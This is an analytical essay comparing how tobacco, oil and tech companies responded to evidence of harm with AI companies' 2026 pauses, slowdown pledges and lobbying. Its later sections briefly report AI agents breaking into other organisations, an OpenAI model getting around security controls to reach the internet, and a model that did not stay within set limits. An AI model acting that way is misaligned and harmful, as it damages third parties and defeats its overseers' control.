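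### Tobacco companies and cancer

In 1939 two American surgeons published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and in 1950 a leading medical journal published stronger evidence, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies founded a research committee on the advice of John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill persuaded them that paying for science would serve them better than avoiding it, because they could fund sceptics and keep the question looking unsettled. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) describes how this programme drew university researchers into conflicts of interest.

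Tobacco companies had no harmless cigarette to sell instead, and any admission could help smokers sue them. An internal memo from their trade association called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. A company couldn't argue that smokers had freely chosen the risk if it had admitted they were addicted.

The limits that tobacco companies accepted were mostly voluntary. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document for a large British company, which shows that the industry knew its voluntary codes on marketing and labels were ineffective. Companies promoted the codes to prevent binding rules and improve their access to governments.

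Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, changed its position after the industry began losing in court. In 1997 it conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". The following year it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. According to Corporate Research Project's *Altria and Philip Morris International*, the company admitted in 1999 that smoking causes cancer.

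Philip Morris then supported a bill to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes, although the industry had fought the agency's earlier attempt to do so all the way to the Supreme Court. McDaniel and Malone read the company's internal documents for *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) and found that its support for the bill was part of a wider effort to repair its image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. According to UCSF (2005), the researchers' university, the company's own market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe.

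Congress rejected one version of the bill in 2004 and passed another in 2009. *Compromise or Capitulation?* criticises the 2009 law for overriding state rules on how cigarettes are made, and for requiring the FDA to consider whether its standards are technically achievable and might encourage smuggling. Companies can cite either requirement to challenge new rules in court.

The profit model fits this history well. Denial protected sales and helped defeat lawsuits for more than 40 years, and admitting the danger cost the companies less once they had paid for a settlement. The evidence was already strong in the 1950s, so the science can't explain why they changed position when they did. Some executives may have had a change of heart, but the documents mostly record commercial reasons. Fear of lawsuits at first discouraged the companies from admitting what they knew, and then the lawsuits themselves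 made further denial too expensive.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, warned the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared every known temperature forecast that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. There were 16 forecasts in 12 documents.

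Ten of the 16 forecasts, or 63%, were statistically consistent with the temperatures later observed. The share rises to 83% if forecasts from the same graph or table count as one. On average, the forecasts predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the average of 0.19°C in 18 academic and government forecasts. The researchers also scored each forecast's skill, with 100% for a perfect match and zero for doing no better than predicting no change. Exxon's forecasts averaged 67%, compared with 69% for the academic and government ones.

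Exxon's public statements about climate science differed from its internal findings. A 1988 internal memo contained a proposal to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon had used a model in 1982 to estimate the difference at 1.3°C.

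Supran overstated the findings somewhat when he called them "the nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's claim that critics had falsely accused it (Potsdam Institute, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*, 2023). The forecasts show what the company's scientists calculated, but no executive in 1982 could know how accurate they would be. Exxon also published some of them in scientific journals. Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, a critic of Exxon, helped pay for the study. Those ties don't remove the conflict between the forecasts and the company's public statements, and anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record.

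Exxon had far more to lose than DuPont, since limits on carbon threatened its main business and it had no substitute of similar size. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder than ozone policy because the costs would fall heavily on a few industries while the benefits would be spread across everyone.

Oil companies responded differently to the evidence of global warming, and profit doesn't explain why. In May 1997 John Browne, the chief executive of BP, said the possibility of a link between emissions and warming was already serious enough to justify action. The leaders of Exxon, which sold much the same products, went on questioning the science for years. Browne's convictions may explain the difference, as may the stronger public concern in Europe.

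In 2009, while Congress was considering a cap on emissions, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said he would prefer a carbon tax. In 2021, Greenpeace secretly recorded an ExxonMobil lobbyist describing the company's support for the tax as a useful talking point because nobody was likely to enact one. The company said he did not speak for it. A company risks little by supporting a measure that has no chance of passing, so such support is weak evidence of what the company wants.

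### Facebook asks for rules

On 30 March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg called for new regulation of harmful content, elections, privacy and moving personal data between services, in an article the Los Angeles Times published as *The internet needs new rules. Let's start in these four areas* (2019). Meyer (2019) remarked in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet* that such a campaign would have seemed absurd a year earlier.

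Facebook had learned in 2015 that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained its users' data without their consent, but journalists revealed the scale of this to the public only in 2018. That May the European Union's strict new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect, and California passed its own privacy law a month later. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Facebook and would fine it $5 billion in July 2019. Facebook had also been heavily criticized after a gunman used it to broadcast his attack on mosques in New Zealand live, two weeks before the article appeared, as DW's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg calls for internet regulation* (2019) notes.

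Zuckerberg's proposals would have cost Facebook relatively little. He wanted every large internet company to publish regular reports on harmful content, which Facebook already did. He recommended that other countries adopt rules like the GDPR, which Facebook already had to follow in Europe, and he preferred one global framework to laws that varied by country and state. He didn't propose limits on the targeted advertising that earned most of Facebook's money.

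The profit model predicts all this, but other explanations fit too. Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had too much power over speech, and he may have meant it. Outside rules would also have let the company share the blame for unpopular decisions. Because Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes, his convictions could have changed the company's policy without pressure from investors. A proposal that seriously hurt Facebook's interests would have been much better evidence of those convictions.

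### When companies ask for limits

| Company | What strict limits threatened | What it could sell instead | What preceded its support for rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | A product earning little | More expensive substitutes, still in development | The ozone hole and the prospect of strict American rules |
| Philip Morris | Its main product | No safe cigarette | Lost lawsuits and a $206 billion settlement |
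| Exxon | Its main product | Nothing on the same scale | A proposed cap on emissions |
| Facebook | Parts of its data and content policies | No replacement needed, since advertising could continue | The GDPR, California's law and public scandals |

Four conditions help to explain the differences:

- A substitute. DuPont expected to make money after CFCs had gone. Exxon and the tobacco companies had no comparable business to move into, and they resisted for decades.

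- Rules that bind competitors. DuPont had lost sales under a ban that applied only at home, so it wanted a treaty. Zuckerberg also asked for standards that covered the whole industry. Companies sometimes support such rules because they burden rivals more, a motive that is hard to tell apart from a wish for fair competition.

- Lawsuits. The risk of being sued gives a company a reason to keep quiet about a danger. Once the evidence is public and the damages are large, it may have more to gain from a settlement and clear rules.

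- Concentrated losses. A company that would bear most of the cost of a limit has a strong reason to fight it. The cost of replacing CFCs was spread thinly over buyers of refrigerators and air conditioners, so few of them had much reason to object.

None of these companies called for binding rules until governments or courts had begun to act against it. By then, the company was often choosing between a rule it could accept and a harsher one. A company's support for regulation is therefore stronger evidence of concern about a danger when no harsher rule is likely.

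Four famous cases can't show how companies usually behave. Johnson Wax gave up CFCs three years before the American ban, but accounts of the ozone story rarely mention it, perhaps because a company that quickly drops a dangerous ingredient makes a dull story. The company also had cheap alternatives, such as pump sprays. Much of what historians know about Philip Morris comes from documents that lawsuits forced it to release, and companies that nobody sues leave no such record. Industries also differ. Brownell and Warner, in *The perils of ignoring history*, found significant similarities in how the food and tobacco industries responded to evidence of harm, but also important differences between the industries themselves.

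Unlike the companies in all four cases, the leading AI companies announced the danger themselves, before any catastrophe. Outside scientists discovered the harm from CFCs and cigarettes, Exxon's scientists warned mainly their managers and other scientists, and journalists exposed what had happened to Facebook's data. An AI company that later dismissed the risk would have to explain its own earlier statements, possibly in court. But announcing a danger early doesn't commit a company to acting on it early. DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if the evidence was good enough, reserved the right to judge that evidence itself, and took 13 years to decide.

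## What AI companies have said and done about slowing down

AI companies have faced public calls to slow down for less than four years, far less time than DuPont took to give up CFCs. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading company paused. Altman said the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where to pause, but that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Anthropic and Meta both released new models in July, before the six months were up. Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI.

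That May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not require them or their companies to do anything.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently or deceive people to any serious degree. He writes that studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This explanation suited a company then trying to catch up with OpenAI. It also implies that Anthropic should slow down once its models are capable enough to be worth studying, which Amodei says they now are.

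In the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees, it finished training the first Claude. Amodei held it back for more internal testing, partly because he feared that releasing it would set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. But how strongly this shows a willingness to give up profit depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose, and nobody knew at the time how large the market for chatbots would be.

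### The option to slow down

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, three days after filing confidentially for its share offering. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how AI at the company had gone from writing short pieces of code to editing whole files. They warned that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but it offered to slow down only if its competitors did too, and the offer delayed nothing that month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer who uses Claude, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor will always refuse.

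The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition similarly argued that society may need a way to gain time, and that nobody yet has the technical or political tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They addressed their request to the US government, not to their employers.

### Pauses after the break-ins

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

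OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and, briefly, its own tests of those models. For several weeks it also stopped training them in the riskier simulated settings, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

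Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced its pause, so outsiders could not verify the pause while it was in effect. Even a company that cared only about money might have stopped tests that were breaking into other people's computers, because the owners could sue. The halt in training is somewhat better evidence of caution, because it slowed the development of the models.

Google was slower to tell the public about a similar case. On 18 September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

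### Amodei's September essay and the replies

Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI, according to his essay of 12 September. AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of agents working together on crimes nobody had asked them to commit. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps:

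1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.

2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.

3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first of Amodei's three steps for pacing AI development. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to voluntarily start setting standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

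Altman replied the same day that he agreed about the pace and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reposted his own 2023 warning, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk's reply included no policy. Hassabis had proposed a gate in July that frontier models would have to pass.

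Evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic, but the companies have not given them everything that "employee-like access" suggests. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes this to the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and to the expense and nuisance of having outsiders in the building. He thinks the commitment was excellent and that the evaluators are still doing useful work. The companies' failure to give full access is evidence that the promise was burdensome to keep.

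### OpenAI pauses again and shelves a model

Later in September an internal OpenAI model got around its security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 28 September news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised concerns that the model did not reliably stay within the limits they set.

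OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to confirm than a pause in training because customers can see that the model is not on sale. However, they can't tell whether OpenAI uses it internally.

OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" but has given no figure. In October, after shelving the model, it still forecast a steep rise in revenue by the end of the year, which suggests it did not expect to lose much. This is only weak evidence that the delay cost little, because companies tend to be optimistic with investors and OpenAI may have planned to release the model a little later.

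### The statements of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the company's safety work had not progressed far enough by January. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects stopping AI development altogether as neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

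Anthropic took three other steps:

- It is holding back some newer models from general release until its filters for detecting misuse improve. Amodei says such holds have caused "costly delays", as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Research on safety and security can go ahead.

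- It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including people who led work on capabilities.

Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wants a law that would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long. As the race model predicts, Anthropic accepts only a short delay alone but would accept a long one if its competitors had to wait too.

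Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. It proposes limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

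OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives a text of N tokens (words or parts of words) a probability of P, its perplexity is the Nth root of 1/P. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

A model's perplexity depends on how its developer divides up the text. Suppose two models both give the same text a probability of one in 2²⁰⁰, but the first divides it into 100 pieces and the second into 200. The first model has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2, although they predict the text equally well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements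 from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the figures come from the company's internal code.

The proposal doesn't delay anything by itself. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI did agree to publish its perplexity results over time, which gives competitors some information about its progress.

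### What each company held back

| Company and date | What it held back | Cost | Who could check | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February–June | Mythos, from general release | "A significant chunk" of its lead, according to Amodei | The public could see that it was not on sale | Sales of other models |
| OpenAI, August | Part of its reinforcement learning, for two weeks; its largest planned run | No figure | Only people with inside access | Sales of existing models |
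| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests; riskier training, for several weeks | No figure | Only people with inside access | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | "Real competitive cost" | Only people with inside access | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No figure | The public can see that it is not on sale | Sales of earlier models |
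| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No figure; Amodei calls the delay "substantial" | Only people with inside access | Smaller-scale research; sales |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Use of new frontier models in capability research, for 14 days | No figure | Only people with inside access | Safety and security research |

Anthropic has let outsiders measure its overall speed of development. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and found that it was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed from the published version of the review most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The review ended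 before the postponed training run would have begun, so METR could not confirm the delay.

### The sceptics' case

Critics of the November announcement argue that Anthropic presented an earlier business decision as a sacrifice. Its October prospectus had already mentioned delaying training by more than a month to guard a new model against theft. Tech Trenches takes this to be the delay announced in November, which is likely given their similar length and purpose. If so, Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors as a risk before presenting it to the public as leadership on safety.

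The earlier disclosure shows that the November essay contained less news than the headlines suggested, but it also makes the delay more credible. As Tech Trenches accepts, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Telling investors and the public about the same delay also suggests that the company has a single position, because a company that told each audience what it wanted to hear would have had more reason to hide the delay from investors.

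Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. These releases don't break any promise, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they mean to slow their work, not stop it. But they show that the training delay hadn't yet reduced Anthropic's sales. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the UA.News article, cites a Yahoo Finance estimate that a pause lasting beyond January might not affect the business until the second half of 2027.

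Tech Trenches also observes that every warning this year came close to a product launch or a financing event, but concedes that it can't prove anyone planned this. The coincidence means little, because Anthropic filed for an offering, listed its shares and released several models this year, so a warning on almost any date would have been close to one of these events. A critic could also point to a political date, since *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, mentions that Anthropic is preparing for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January.

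Anthropic's share price is the strongest evidence against the view that the delay was expensive. On 30 November the shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This added roughly $260 billion to the company's value and about $3.5 billion to each founder's holding. Anthropic joined MSCI's stock indexes the same day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the essay. A broker, Yorkville Ives, also began covering the company with a favourable rating.

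The sceptics can't fully rely on both the early disclosure and the share price. If investors had known about the delay since October, they had already allowed for its cost when they bought shares in the offering. The rise on 30 November would then be weak evidence of what the delay cost, although it suggests that Amodei's call for new laws did not deter many investors.

Anthropic's defenders point to what the company has given up. In October Amodei wrote that it had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He has also said that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue to serve its mission. The staff transfers are another sacrifice, because researchers who spend six months on security are not building the next model. Most of the evidence for these sacrifices comes from Amodei himself, though anyone could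 see that Mythos was not generally available.

### How expensive a sincere delay has to be

A delay is evidence about a company's motives only if a company indifferent to safety would have refused it. Looking careful can bring customers, recruits and friendlier regulators, so a company that cares only about money will delay if those benefits are worth more than the delay costs. A company that also cares about safety will accept a higher cost, up to the value of those benefits plus the value its controllers place on the extra safety. An observer can tell the two companies apart only when the cost falls between these two limits.

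Suppose looking careful is worth $2 billion to any company, and the people who control a sincere company also value the extra safety at $3 billion. Sincere and insincere companies would both accept a delay that costs $1 billion, so accepting it doesn't show which kind a company is. Only a sincere company would accept a delay that costs $4 billion. Neither would accept one that costs $6 billion, so refusing a very expensive delay doesn't prove that a company is insincere.

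Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. Epoch AI thinks freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four months, and six weeks is more than a third of that gap. But Anthropic can use the idle chips to serve customers, and Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research will make up some, though far from all, of the lost time.

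Anthropic's strategy makes B large, because the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes to start works only if responsible practices attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice merely to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of the practice's importance. As the strategy succeeds, companies gain more from caution, and outsiders find it harder to tell a sincere company from a calculating one.

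By this test, the four months without a general release of Mythos are stronger evidence than the six weeks in November. The delay was longer, it kept a finished product off the market, and outsiders could see it. It also had a commercial benefit, because calling a model too dangerous for the public advertises how capable it is. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra has similar strengths as evidence. But a company that feared customers would sue or leave after an accident might also withhold a model that ignores instructions.

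Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, has supported both sides of this argument. In Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he rejected the claim by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that Anthropic was spreading fear for commercial gain. Drawing on his own experience of corporate spin, he concluded that the company's leaders "aren't faking it". He has since argued that slowing down suits the laboratories financially, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last and investors can more easily see a path to profit if the spending stops growing. Amodei may sincerely want a slowdown that would also make his company more profitable.

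### Whether a company's business predicts its stance

| Company | How it earns money | Stated position | Costly act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells closed models | Slow the whole frontier, by law; no full stop | Held back Mythos; delayed a training run |
| OpenAI | Sells closed models | Limits based on standards that developers share | Paused its most capable models; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
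| Google DeepMind | Parent sells advertising, cloud services and chips | Hassabis proposed a gate for frontier models | Offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to a trusted group at first |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Sells Grok; leases data centres to competitors | Musk agreed with Amodei | Musk's reply named none |
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Its chief executive disagrees that the industry should slow down | None to make, since it would lose orders only if customers slowed |
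| Investors in Anthropic | Gain if the shares rise | Bought the shares despite the warnings | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell closed models, and Nvidia, which makes chips, take positions that fit their business interests. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose customers by slowing down alone but could save a great deal of money if everyone slowed down together, and both ask for rules that bind the others. According to a Chinese article from UA.News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman about slowing down. Nvidia would get fewer orders for its chips if companies developed fewer new models.

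Other companies' business positions could be used to predict either support for a slowdown or opposition to it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could catch up if the frontier slowed, but they might find it harder than a large company to pay for compulsory tests. Meta has released many of its models with open weights. Alexandr Wang, its head of AI, publicly warned against handing society over to AI after reports that Claude had solved a famous mathematical problem, but that warning is not a position on how fast companies should go. A slowdown by SpaceX's competitors could give Grok time to catch up, but SpaceX would lose rent if Anthropic, its largest customer, needed fewer data centres. Musk's agreement with Amodei would fit the interest in catching up, and his silence about specific policies would fit the interest in rent, so no reply he gave could have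 counted against the theory.

Investors' interests depend on what else they own. Someone who owns shares only in Anthropic might welcome rules that cut the cost of competing, while someone who also owns Nvidia shares would lose money on them because AI companies would buy fewer chips. Buying Anthropic shares shows that investors were willing to own the company at that price, not that they want it to slow down.

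Business position also can't explain why the companies changed their minds. Anthropic and OpenAI were already selling closed models in 2023, but neither paused then. By September 2026, both wanted the industry to slow down. Their models had become much more capable, their agents had broken into other organisations, and they were preparing to go public. The first two changes support the companies' own explanation, and the third supports the sceptics'. But OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to sell, which is hard to explain as a way of impressing investors.

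The two companies also disagree about who should decide. Amodei wants public agencies that can block a dangerous model, whereas OpenAI relies on standards the developers share and has not said what governments should do. The companies earn their money in very similar ways, so something other than profit must account for part of the difference, perhaps their leaders' beliefs about government. OpenAI has also asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal, which suggests it knows an agreement among companies may not be enough.

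### Signatures and resignations

The employees' petition makes it harder to say what any single company wants. Its signatories work for competing companies but agree about the pace of AI. More than 1,200 people had signed before Amodei published his September essay, which linked to the petition and used its phrase. Altman said pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. At both companies, then, people were arguing for a slowdown before their chief executive publicly asked for one.

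This sequence fits Cyert and March's picture of the firm as a coalition, in which leaders keep an important group on board by adopting part of what it wants. It also fits the simpler explanation that leaders and staff saw the same test results and reached the same conclusion. An employee risks little by signing when so many colleagues sign, and even less when the chief executive agrees.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race toward AI that improves itself. NDTV reported that he gave up unvested equity. That sacrifice is good evidence that he believed what he said, though one resignation does not show how many of his former colleagues agree. A company can also become more united simply because its critics have left.

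The clearest case of employees affecting what a company did is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI's leaders planned to release but shelved after the company's researchers objected. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had forced the board to take back Sam Altman as chief executive, even though the board no longer trusted him. Employees can evidently change OpenAI's course in either direction, so predicting whether it will slow down requires knowing what its researchers think as well as what Altman says.

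Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but argues that they make the danger worse, because a company known for its caution makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. The employees could answer that someone less careful would take their place, but this argument has the same weakness when they make it as when Anthropic uses it to justify taking part in the race.

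## How AI companies influence legislation

Amodei and Altman both ask for rules that would bind their competitors too, and only governments can make such rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy how the industry tries to shape it. The experts most often named six channels:

- Agenda-setting (15 interviews). Companies influence which problems officials think about and which solutions seem realistic.

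- Advocacy (13). Lobbyists, executives and trade groups argue for or against particular measures.

- Academic capture (10). Companies pay for research, or hire the researchers whom officials would otherwise consult.

- Information management (9). Companies control much of what officials learn about their systems.

- Cultural capture through status (7). Officials defer to people they admire.

- Media capture (7). Companies affect how journalists cover AI.

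These counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how effective it is. The interviews also predate the 2026 election spending. But nobody has to disclose agenda-setting, the channel experts mentioned most, and public records cover only part of advocacy.

### Registered lobbying

Under US law, paid advocates must register as lobbyists if they contact officials more than once for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. Companies with lobbyists on staff report each quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which government bodies they contacted. They don't have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each bill.

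| Company | July–September 2026 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9m | – |
| Nvidia | $2.15m | – |
| Anthropic | $2.11m | $3.53m |
| OpenAI | $1.53m | $2.22m |
| Google | – | About $6.5m |
| Microsoft | – | About $5m |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's total, which was the highest of any large technology company that quarter. The other third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which took them from the filings. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives the half-year totals and reports that OpenAI had nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic had nearly tripled it. Nvidia spent more than three times as much in the third quarter as in all of 2024.

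*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the three figures above add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses the tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. That makes Nvidia hard to compare with the others, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the same three figures. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms report separately.

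All these sums are tiny compared with the companies' income. Anthropic spent about one dollar in every 8,000 of its third-quarter revenue on federal lobbying, an even smaller share than Google's in 2014, which Zingales found surprisingly low. Even so, Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, Washington's lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

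The subjects listed in lobbying filings reveal more about the companies' interests than the spending totals do. In the second quarter, Anthropic focused on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter, it also lobbied on a bill that would make data centre developers pay for the electricity their sites use, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, AI safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. This protection would remove one of the legal obstacles to a joint slowdown, but competitors could also misuse it to coordinate on matters unrelated to safety.

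Anthropic lobbies for safety standards, and it spent more than OpenAI in both periods. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Comments from the public

Before a federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider written comments from anyone who sends them. Some scholars fear that companies use this process for "information capture", overwhelming regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested this using comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments, dropped very short and duplicate ones, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

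Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies achieve information capture through comments alone.

Companies may leave some of this work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. They can also present their evidence in private meetings. Citations also don't show whether a comment changed anything. A study of 854 federal rules, discussed by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

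In February 2025, the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received 10,068 responses. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify the full set. Technology companies mostly asked for light regulation, help in competing with other countries, and federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Civil society groups asked for accountability and protection from harm. Few companies other than Anthropic argued for safety measures.

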